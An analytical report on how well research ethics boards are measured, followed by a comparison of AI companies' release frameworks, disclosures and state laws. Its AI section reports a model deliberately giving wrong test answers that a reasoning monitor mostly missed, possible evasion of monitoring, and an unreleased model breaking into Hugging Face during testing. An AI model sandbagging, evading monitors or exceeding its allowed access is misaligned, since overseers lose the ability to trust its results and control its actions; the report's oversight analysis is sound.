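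These records cover a large change in the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that the Common Rule governs federally supported research on people. A revised version took effect in January 2019. It exempted more kinds of study from review, ended compulsory yearly reviews for many low-risk studies, and required consent forms to begin with the key information. Officials said the changes would reduce researchers' burdens and protect participants better.

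Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, tested both promises using the VA's records for 2016 to 2024. The burden fell. The share of studies exempt from the rule's requirements rose from 6.1% to 21.9%, and the share of audited studies that needed continuing review fell from 83.2% to 46.9%.

Tsan used five measures of protection. There was no significant trend in studies conducted without a board's approval, of which there was one in nine years, or in serious, unexpected adverse events related to the research. The other three measures got worse. Missing consent rose from 0.03% to 0.12% of the documents audited. Missing permission to use people's health information, which American privacy law requires separately, rose from 0.56% to 0.85%. A few more researchers continued working after their board's approval had lapsed.

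In the January 2025 version of the paper, Tsan concluded that the new rule had impaired protection. In the version published in March, after peer review, Tsan wrote only that it "appeared to" do so, but still held the rule largely responsible in the discussion.

The longer record makes that conclusion hard to accept. An earlier paper by Tsan and Puglisi (2023), in *Protecting human subjects participating in research*, uses the same audits and goes back to 2010. The table combines the two papers. Each year runs from June to May, so the year labelled 2018 ended more than seven months before the new rule took effect.

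| Year | Studies under the new rule | Consent documents missing or unsigned | Serious, unexpected, related adverse events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | none | 0.11% | 29 |
| 2014 | none | 0.10% | 13 |
| 2015 | none | 0.11% | 45 |
| 2016 | none | 0.03% | 15 |
| 2017 | none | 0.04% | 13 |
| 2018 | none | 0.10% | 39 |
| 2019 | not recorded | 0.10% | 15 |
| 2020 | 29% | 0.07% | 18 |
| 2021 | 48% | 0.39% | 13 |
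| 2022 | 61% | 0.06% | 19 |
| 2023 | 71% | 0.10% | 20 |
| 2024 | 77% | 0.12% | 25 |

Tsan starts the comparison in 2016, when the consent failure rate was the lowest on record. By 2024 the rate had more than tripled. The paper reports a 300% increase, calculated from rounded rates, but the raw counts give about 260%. The rate had been 0.36% in 2012 and 0.11% in 2013 and 2015, and it was back to 0.10% by 2018, before any study came under the new rule. From 2015 to 2024, the rate rose by about 6%.

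The failures also don't follow the spread of the new rule. Consent was missing less often in 2022, when the rule covered 61% of studies, than in 2018, when it covered none. It was missing most often in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when staff audited fewer than half as many documents as in 2018. The failures involving health information don't follow the rule's spread either, since their rate was 0.85% in both 2015 and 2024.

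Researchers kept working after approval had lapsed in only 12 cases over nine years. The mix of studies being compared also changed. The rule excused many low-risk studies from continuing review, so those that still needed it were probably more complicated on average, and their lapse rate could rise even if nobody became less careful.

Rosenfeld (2025), in a review of Tsan's paper, also considered the conclusion too strong, because the large percentage changes came from very few incidents. He suggested that the requirement for a single board to review most multi-site studies could also have caused the changes, by moving some oversight work from professional staff to research teams. In that case, the revised rule would still be responsible, but through the single-board requirement rather than the cut in continuing review.

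Comparing studies under the old rule with studies under the new one in the same years could help to separate these explanations. For several years, the VA had both kinds, often in the same hospital, but Tsan does not report their failures separately. The comparison would be flawed because the studies under the old rule were mostly older, though it would remove the effect of the pandemic and anything else that affected all studies in the same year.

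Adverse events are the most important measure here, but also the least conclusive. They rose from 15 in 2016 to 25 in 2024, but there were 45 in 2015 and 39 in 2018. In the three years before the change, there were 67 events in 10,938 audited studies (0.61%), compared with 95 in 16,879 (0.56%) in the five years from 2020. Without 2018, though, the later rate is about 50% higher than the earlier one. Because a single year determines whether the rate rose or fell, the data can't show either that the rule hurt people or that the VA cut continuing review safely.

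The measure also counts only unexpected harms, so when a board approves a study that is far too dangerous, the resulting injuries may not count if the consent form fully described the danger. The boards themselves decide which events were serious, unexpected and related to the research, so a board that investigates thoroughly could look worse than one that doesn't. The rates are per study, although one study may have ten participants and another a thousand.

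Tsan and Puglisi had reached a much more favorable conclusion from data for 2010 to 2021. Adverse events had fallen by 70%, two other measures had improved, none had deteriorated, and the VA's protections "appeared to be effective". The same audits therefore supported opposite conclusions depending on the start and end years. Low rates of harm can't show that review works without some idea of what the rates would have been with less review or none.

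### Whether harm counts can measure review

Better records would make trends in harm easier to see, but some ethicists doubt that harm is the right thing to count. At a government webinar in October 2024, Luke Gelinas, who chairs review boards at the commercial company Advarra, argued against judging a board by asking participants whether research had harmed them. OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) summarises the discussion.

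Gelinas argued that participants may come to harm even when a board does its job well, because research is uncertain and the board cannot control how the researchers behave, and that they may escape harm when a board does its job badly. Judging boards by the number of harms would therefore wrongly blame many good boards and clear many bad ones. Participants may also be unable to tell who was at fault. If someone did not understand the risks, the board may have approved a confusing form, or a researcher may have rushed through a clear one.

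Luck can make a careful board look worse than a careless one. Suppose, for illustration, that careful review lowers the chance that a study seriously harms someone from 2% to 1%, and each board reviews 100 studies. About 63% of careful boards would see at least one such harm, and about 13% of careless boards would see none.

Gelinas would instead ask whether the board, given the information it had, was justified in concluding that the study met regulatory requirements, such as minimising risks and keeping them reasonable in relation to the benefits. Fernandez Lynch similarly proposes judging boards by whether their decisions were reasonable, much as courts judge doctors accused of malpractice, because regulations use words such as "reasonable" and "equitable", which allow several acceptable answers. In her view, boards promise that the studies they approve are ethically acceptable, but not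 that nobody will get hurt.

A trial of oxygen treatment for premature babies supports part of this argument. Between 2004 and 2009, 22 American sites randomly assigned babies to a higher or lower range of blood oxygen, both within professional guidelines, to see which better prevented an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to GAO, babies in the lower range had less eye disease but were significantly more likely to die. The deaths do not by themselves show that the boards were careless, since doctors outside the trial could have chosen the same oxygen levels. In 2013, OHRP found that the consent form approved by the lead university's board did not describe reasonably foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. An investigator could judge that form from what the board knew at the time.

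Even that judgement was disputed. OHRP suspended its action against the university while it worked out which risks count as reasonably foreseeable, and was still finalising its guidance almost ten years later.

The same trial shows why outcomes can't be left out. Before it, the guidelines accepted both oxygen ranges, so a panel of experts would probably have called either one reasonable. The guidelines changed after doctors counted deaths and found that the lower range was more dangerous. Reviewers who share a mistaken belief will find each other's decisions reasonable, and only results from outside the review can correct that belief. This is the same problem of shared evidence that weakened Condorcet's theorem.

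Gelinas's argument is therefore a strong reason not to blame a board for one injury or trust it because of one year without any. It is a weaker objection to comparing large groups of studies, because luck tends to even out. With the invented numbers above, 10,000 carefully reviewed studies would lead to about 100 serious harms, and 10,000 carelessly reviewed ones to about 200. Comparing boards is still difficult because some review riskier research than others. A cancer hospital's board, however good, would look worse than a psychology department's.

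### Controlled trials and their substitutes

Random assignment would deal with that difficulty. Resnik (2015), in *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness*, argues that more studies of boards' membership, speed and consistency will not show whether the boards work unless researchers also collect data on participants' welfare and rights. Resnik recommends considering randomised controlled trials or studies that follow groups of participants forward in time.

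Tsan and Puglisi agree that a trial in which some studies go through review and others don't would be ideal, but they give three reasons why nobody can run one. The Common Rule forbids starting most research without approval, there is no accepted measure of protection, and leaving participants without independent oversight could be unethical, given what happened before review existed.

These are good reasons not to abolish review for half of all studies as an experiment, but weaker reasons not to compare two kinds of review. Nobody knows whether yearly review of a low-risk study helps, so it would be hard to call either requiring or skipping it unethical. The number of studies needed is a bigger obstacle. If serious, unexpected events occur in about 0.5% of studies, as at the VA, a trial would need roughly 9,000 studies in each group to have a good chance of detecting that one kind of review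 halved that rate. Researchers could learn much sooner about more common outcomes, such as whether participants understood the main risks.

The 2024 webinar examined four more practical approaches. In OHRP and FDA's summary, each one gets at something different:

- Staff can monitor studies after approval. Pennsylvania State University has a programme that helps research teams with consent, recruitment and data before they enrol anyone, and its staff also audit the review process afterwards. Monitoring can reveal what researchers do in practice, but a breach may be the researcher's fault.
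- Outsiders can accredit or peer-review the board. In a survey of administrators at accredited organisations, 73% said accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. Only 41% of those invited replied, and all of them worked for organisations that had gone to the trouble of getting accredited. A newer network of universities, including the University of California and Stanford, sends peers to watch boards' meetings as well as read their policies.
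- Participants can describe their experience. They are the only people who know whether the consent form prepared them for what happened, though Gelinas's objections apply.
- Observers can assess the quality of deliberation, the approach closest to Stark's research. They can find out whether members considered the risks at all, but a thoughtful discussion may still end in a mistake.

Holly Taylor, the ethicist who moderated the webinar, said the field did not yet know how to measure any component of effectiveness well. She also called public trust the "Holy Grail" of effectiveness. Public trust may be a worthwhile aim for research, but it does not measure how well participants are protected.

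Gelinas's proposed test already has some discouraging results. *Much Remains for IRBs to Learn About Performance Measurement* reports that only 20% of the 104 protocols in the study by Lidz and colleagues met all eight criteria the Common Rule requires for approval. Most of the other protocols may have been harmless, but the boards had not done everything needed to justify approving them.

Evaluators could also send boards fictitious studies with known flaws, as GAO did in 2009. Of these methods, this comes closest to measuring the share of flaws that boards catch, because whoever writes the study knows what the board should find. In *Participant Protection Is IRB's Mission, but Difficult to Measure*, Jon Newlin, who runs a research protection programme in New York State, calls such tests cumbersome but suggests that institutions could use them for internal improvement if a few people there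 knew about the test. The results would cover only the kinds of flaw included in the fictitious studies.

SACHRP, a committee that advises the health department on research protections, recommended relying in the short term on established methods such as inspections, accreditation and peer review. These are practical, but they are mostly ways to check whether boards have good procedures.

### Federal oversight after the 2025 cuts

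The federal government nearly ran the kind of trial that might have answered some of these questions. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) describes the plans of Molly Klote, a retired Army doctor who became director of OHRP early in 2025. Klote thought several parts of the revised Common Rule rested on expert opinion, with no data on whether they worked. Her examples included the key information in consent forms and the use of a single board for multi-site studies.

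Agencies can waive parts of the rule for research purposes, so Klote wanted to run randomised trials of different requirements and use the results to write better ones. The VA had verbally agreed to pay for a coordinator for five years, and the National Institutes of Health had verbally agreed to fund audits of research that nobody had complained about, which would have helped make up for OHRP's lack of routine inspections.

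Klote lost her job on 18 July 2025, after six months, in the government-wide staff cuts. The agreement for the coordinator still needed signatures, and she doubted that OHRP had enough staff left to pursue it. OHRP's deputy director and a division director had taken early retirement. The audit plan ended because the official who had promised the money had retired suddenly. Work also stopped on an online tool to help institutions decide which projects need review, because Klote had been doing much of the work.

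OHRP was already small before the cuts, with about 21 staff by GAO's count, three or four of them in the compliance division. An office that small can stop doing an entire type of work when it loses a few experienced people.

Ethics review continued after the cuts, and the Congressional Research Service's overview from April 2026 still describes review boards as one of the main ways the Common Rule protects participants. Institutions kept their duties, but the government lost some of its ability to check their work or find out which duties help. Klote told Defino that she had wanted to deregulate, and the trials could have shown which rules the government could safely drop. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, from the American philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, now urges Congress to make the health department develop measures of boards' effectiveness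 that include patient protection.

### Ethics review of AI research

Ordinary ethics boards are poorly placed to judge the wider effects of AI. Under the Common Rule, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results, such as effects on public policy, among the risks they consider. A board reviewing a trial of an AI tutor would consider what might happen to the pupils in the trial, but not what might happen to schools if every pupil had an AI tutor. Much AI research never reaches a board, because training a model on public text does not usually count as research on human participants.

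Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. Researchers who apply for certain grants must describe the risks their project poses to society, or to groups within it, and say what they will do about them. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and may discuss it with the researchers and ask for changes. The researchers don't receive the money until they complete the process.

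*Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, evaluates the first year of a review panel that considered 41 proposals to an AI grant programme. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, misuse of the results by others, and datasets that represented some groups badly. All 26 researchers who answered the survey said they would be willing to submit future projects for review. Fifteen of them (58%, 95% confidence interval 37% to 77%) said the review had influenced the design of their project.

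Researchers' willingness to return shows that they find the process tolerable, which matters for getting a university to adopt it. The 58% figure is more useful, because a review can only make a project safer by changing it. But the figure is self-reported, and some researchers may have wanted to sound responsive. Independent readers could compare the plans from before and after the review, without knowing which was which, and judge which dealt with the risks better.

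The evaluation did not measure harm to society, and could hardly have done so after one year, when many of the projects had barely started. Stanford later extended the review to other grant programmes, which suggests that people there value it but is little evidence about whether the funded projects did less damage. This new kind of review has begun with measures similar to those of medical ethics boards, which for half a century have mostly measured their own speed and their researchers' satisfaction.

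Stanford's review has one advantage over a review just before a model's release: it takes place before the researchers have done the work, when changing the plan is easy and withholding the grant is a real threat. Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion about accountability also favours an early review, since people are more self-critical before they have committed themselves. By the time an AI company reviews a finished model, the company has paid to train it and may have announced a release date.

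### From consenting participants to everyone else

Unlike participants in a drug trial, people exposed to a new model don't individually consent to the risk, so a release review has no real equivalent of the consent forms that take up much of an ethics board's time. Users may accept the company's terms, but if a criminal uses the model to steal hospital records, the patients have not agreed to anything. The reviewers of a release therefore have to justify the risk in some other way, by making it very small or by giving the public a say through its government.

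A bad decision by an ethics board usually affects one study, whose participants are known and can be contacted afterwards. A widely used AI model reaches millions of people within days, and nobody has a list of everyone it might harm. If a fraudster uses it to write a convincing letter, the victim may never find out that a model was involved. Counting harms per release would therefore be even less reliable than counting them per study. The VA could not tell whether serious harm had risen even though it audited more than 3,000 studies in a typical year, and an AI company makes only a handful of major releases.

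Testers can give an AI model the same dangerous request with a safeguard on and then off, whereas an ethics board can't put the same patients through a trial twice. A company can also randomly assign conversations to two versions of a filter and compare how often each fails. These experiments avoid several obstacles to Resnik's trials. However, they test the safeguards, and a company with good safeguards could still make bad decisions about when to rely on them.

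Gelinas's distinction between a decision and its outcome also applies to AI releases. A company that releases a model without a disaster may have judged the risk correctly or may have been lucky. To tell which, a later reviewer needs to know what evidence the company had when it decided, including any results that weighed against release. That requires a record made at the time, because people who know the outcome can easily believe they expected it. Such a record is not enough by itself, because a decision can be reasonable given the evidence and still rest on a belief that later turns out to be false, as in the oxygen trial.

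The VA's auditors had nine years of data from before the Common Rule changed, so readers can see that 2016 was an unusually good year. A company that drops a test or shortens a review when it revises its safety framework will need similar records of how the old procedure performed. It could also run both versions side by side for a few releases and compare the problems each one catches. The revised Common Rule applied to new studies everywhere from the same day, so researchers never had that comparison.

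## How AI companies decide on releases and what they disclose

Most AI releases need no outside approval, unlike risky studies on people. The company that built the model chooses which dangers to look for, sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough.

### Who decides at each company

Each framework starts with a list of dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that could automate research. OpenAI tests for dangers in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Experts could reasonably dispute either list. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added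 harmful manipulation to its own framework.

The companies then set thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI says it will not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. In biology, High roughly means that a model could help a novice create a known severe threat, and Critical that it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one. These definitions are fairly clear, but the framework leaves the hardest judgement, whether the risks have been "sufficiently minimized", to whoever makes the decision.

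The table shows who that is at four companies, using the versions that Google DeepMind published in September 2025 and Microsoft in February 2025.

| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts, who draft a risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
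| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders | Management, though the board can reverse a decision | Management, after the advisory group reviews the change |
| Google DeepMind | Staff, who write a safety case when a model reaches a threshold | An internal governance body | The company |
| Microsoft | Staff | Executive officers or their delegates | The company, after its chief responsible AI officer reviews the change |

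None of these frameworks gives a veto to anyone entirely outside the company. Anthropic's Trust comes closest, but for most decisions it only learns the result. However, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report when Anthropic concludes that AI is creating a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk. This is a sensible place for an extra check, because a company under commercial pressure could easily persuade itself that its rivals would do the same anyway. But Anthropic's executives decide how to argue their case, so they have some influence over whether the check applies.

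Outsiders also learn about some risks late. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it concludes that a model used only by its staff poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it has 30 days from then to publish an analysis. It may reach that conclusion some time after its staff start using the model.

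### Advisers without authority

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision, as The Decoder reported when the framework came out. Technology companies have also set up outside advisory boards, two of which ended badly.

In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before its first meeting.

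Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Axon paused the project after criticism from the public and the board, but nine board members still resigned.

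Axon's board could change a decision when the company was willing to listen. Otherwise, its main power was to embarrass the company publicly. OpenAI's advisory group consists of insiders, who would find that harder. If OpenAI published the group's recommendation with each release, readers could at least see when management had overruled the group.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them on its own, given suitable tools and access.

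On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer suited its models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. It released Astra two days later.

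The framework allowed the release because it requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches Critical but does not prohibit releasing it. OpenAI restricted access to the most powerful cyber tools and acknowledged that this would also hinder some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But the public had only two days between the final finding and the release, and OpenAI was applying rules it had already called out of date.

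OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is detailed, but readers can check some parts much better than others. Many of its results compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What OpenAI reported | Basis for it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Astra may help novices create known biological threats | Four tests of laboratory knowledge, three of them above OpenAI's thresholds | Whether the conclusion fits the scores, but not all of the questions |
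| Astra is below Critical in biology | Four tests of biological design and prediction, none above the threshold | Whether the tests sound relevant |
| Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for serious misbehaviour | A simulation using tasks from OpenAI's own staff | Very little, because the tasks are internal |
| Astra resists hidden malicious instructions better than Sol | 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan | An outside company ran the test |
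| Astra may be able to evade monitoring | OpenAI's tests, and brief tests by the UK AI Security Institute | A government body found abilities that could make this possible |
| OpenAI monitors all internal use of Astra with tools | OpenAI's description | Nothing |

The biology results show how much a reader can learn from a well-reported test. Astra scored 56% on a 322-question test about problems in virology experiments. OpenAI had set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts reached. On another test, about fixing laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%.

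A third test has 60 unpublished questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in books. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI chose this more cautious method but published both scores, so readers can see that the scoring method determined whether Astra exceeded the threshold.

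This adjustment deals with open refusals, but a model could also give wrong answers on purpose. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a different test and hide it, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Although OpenAI had seen Astra do this only when told to, the finding makes every reassuring score in the card less trustworthy, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it.

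OpenAI also changed how it tests for Critical biological ability. It retired two of its three earlier tests, added three new ones and based its conclusion on the resulting four. The new tests may well be better, and OpenAI reported results from the retired tests one last time. But it chose the replacements itself, and a reader can't tell whether it did so before or after seeing Astra's scores on them.

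The card's change log is also useful because it publicly lists OpenAI's corrections. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would behave reliably elsewhere. It also removed a comparison chart that it thought was confusing. Later in September, it corrected several health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. However, people who relied on the card in the first week had a less cautious version. *Safety overview*, the short summary from launch day, still has the original claim about alignment without the added warning. It also leaves out what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether anyone disagreed.

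OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for these practices. Moving the review earlier fits Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion about accountability, and would also cover the period when a model is already dangerous to test but nobody has proposed releasing it.

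### A study that graded the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published a comparison of companies' written safety promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. The paper gives supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores, so readers who disagree can see exactly where.

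Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined score was widest for governance, at 20% versus 75%. This suggests that companies could improve a lot without new science, for example by appointing a risk officer. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

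No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many also said they "may consider" pausing development, which commits them to very little. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified.

Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' documents, so the low scores don't measure how unsafe the models were. A company could do careful work that its framework doesn't mention, or ignore an excellent framework. The scores also reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could raise its score by adding a few paragraphs. The benchmark came partly from SaferAI's earlier work, and researchers who cared more about test quality than organisational structure might have ranked the companies differently. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

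The study does show that a reader could predict little from these documents. If a company doesn't state in its framework what result would stop a release, nobody can tell afterwards whether it broke its promise.

### Late reports and changed commitments

Some departures from good practice are easy to see because a document is late or missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short document similar to a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. A late report may contain good evidence, but it is not available to people deciding at release whether the model is safe enough to try.

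Other departures become public only because the company admits them. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its first framework. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic methods for measuring a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to provide the promised safety margin. The company judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

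The delay was reported exactly, as three days, but the weaker tests probably mattered more because they could have made a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic promised in response to track such gaps. It also extended the time allowed between rounds of testing from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That may be right, but the change also made the original commitment easier to keep.

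Companies can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic's first framework required the company to define the tests for the next level of danger before it built models at the current one. The company dropped this commitment in March 2025. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer had to be protected from theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic explained that the main danger it was guarding against involved many people getting past the model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little to the risk. The argument is plausible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no release depended on it.

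The February 2026 rewrite was a much bigger change. The central promise of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the company now makes that promise only under certain conditions. For example, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one and it can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Some of them may have chosen to work for Anthropic because of those promises, and publishing a new version does not undo that choice.

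In July 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which was later central to its disagreement with outside reviewers. If progress would have slowed to half its normal pace without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace of progress but would not cross the threshold under the new wording. Anthropic reasoned that progress might continue at the same rate in such a case, whereas it wants to use the threshold to detect progress that feeds on itself.

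Anthropic records these changes in a public log and explains most of them. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Even with both, outsiders often have to judge by timing, and a change that makes a rule easier to meet deserves more suspicion when the company is about to need that change.

The hardest departures to detect are steps that staff skip. In the summer of 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In a blog post quoted by Axios, OpenAI said it believed, based on later testing, that the safeguards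 on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but did not use them on this model, and readers could not have learned that from any published framework.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. According to eWeek, staff must stop the process if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This is better than letting work continue until somebody decides to stop it, because uncertainty and delay both lead to a halt. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so a company in a hurry would have a strong reason to cut it back.

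### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found these stronger models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

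OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The employees' doubts are opinions rather than test results, and "many" could mean a small share of staff at companies this size. Worried employees may also be more willing than others to talk to reporters. But some of these employees have seen the models at work and read evidence the public has not, so their opinions are more informative than an outsider's reading of a framework. Their doubts also suggest that the companies' procedures had not settled the question for the people closest to it.

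Anthropic addresses the problem of staff keeping quiet better than most companies do. Under its policy, at least 200 employees receive the complete risk report. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to see it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing. Staff can also report violations anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. These channels are for reports that the company broke its own policy, so an employee who thinks it followed the policy and still made a dangerous decision has a less obvious place to complain.

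Anthropic's reply to Axios also shows a weakness in judging companies by their release decisions. A model that helps write the next model's code, or that can break out of a test, may cause serious harm without being released. OpenAI now requires its most capable models to pass an alignment test before its own staff can use them widely, which at least creates an internal decision that someone could later examine.

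### What the law requires

Until recently, all of this was voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they manage risks from internal use. They must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. If a developer makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

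New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

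The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code also asks them to send the office a report on each model's risks and to report serious incidents.

| Duty | Where it applies | What it provides |
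|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Procedure |
| Justify changes to the framework | California | Procedure |
| Protect whistleblowers | California | Procedure, though it may bring out evidence |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments | California | Some evidence |
| Give a regulator a report on the model's risks | European Union | Evidence, but mainly for the regulator |
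| Report serious incidents | California, New York, European Union | Outcomes |
| Commission a yearly independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Depends on what the auditors examine |

Most of the duties concern procedure. Incident reports are the clearest exception because they record what happened, but a company can report only what it notices. A developer that monitors its models closely could therefore report more incidents than a careless one.

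The Illinois audits could be very useful or nearly worthless, depending on what the auditors check. If they only check whether the right person signed each form, they will learn little more than the inspectors who read ethics boards' minutes. They would learn more by repeating some of the tests or searching the company's records for incidents the company missed. New York City's hiring law shows how much can go wrong when the rules leave these choices to the auditor.

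California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. For a company with billions in revenue, $1 million is a small cost, though a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt more.

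The best-known frameworks may not be the ones that legally bind the companies. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit the California and EU rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise says that its policy is voluntary and that it deals with legal requirements in separate documents. Keeping the documents separate lets a company change its more ambitious promises without necessarily changing its legal ones. That makes it easier to experiment with stronger commitments, but readers who see a company praised for its framework could easily assume that the law enforces all of it.

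### Whether the process predicts the model

Even a complete and accurate account of how a company built a model would not show how often the model makes serious mistakes. Finding that out requires testing it. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but a machine-learning model learns much of its behaviour from data and rewards, so it can make serious mistakes even when its developers followed sensible steps at every stage.

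In 2024, for example, Amsterdam's public register of algorithms had an entry for a program that estimated which homes people might be renting out illegally to tourists. Under the heading "Performance", the city explained that this kind of program can approximate reality quite well and that its developers had taken care not to fit it too closely to past cases. The city did not say how often the program was wrong, so residents could not tell from that passage how likely an inspector was to visit the wrong home.

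OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face supports the same point. Its researchers knew far more about the model's training than an outsider could learn from any published document, and they still underestimated the model. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," said Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, in Constantin's account. If the people who built the model couldn't predict its behaviour from the process, readers of a framework are unlikely to be able to.

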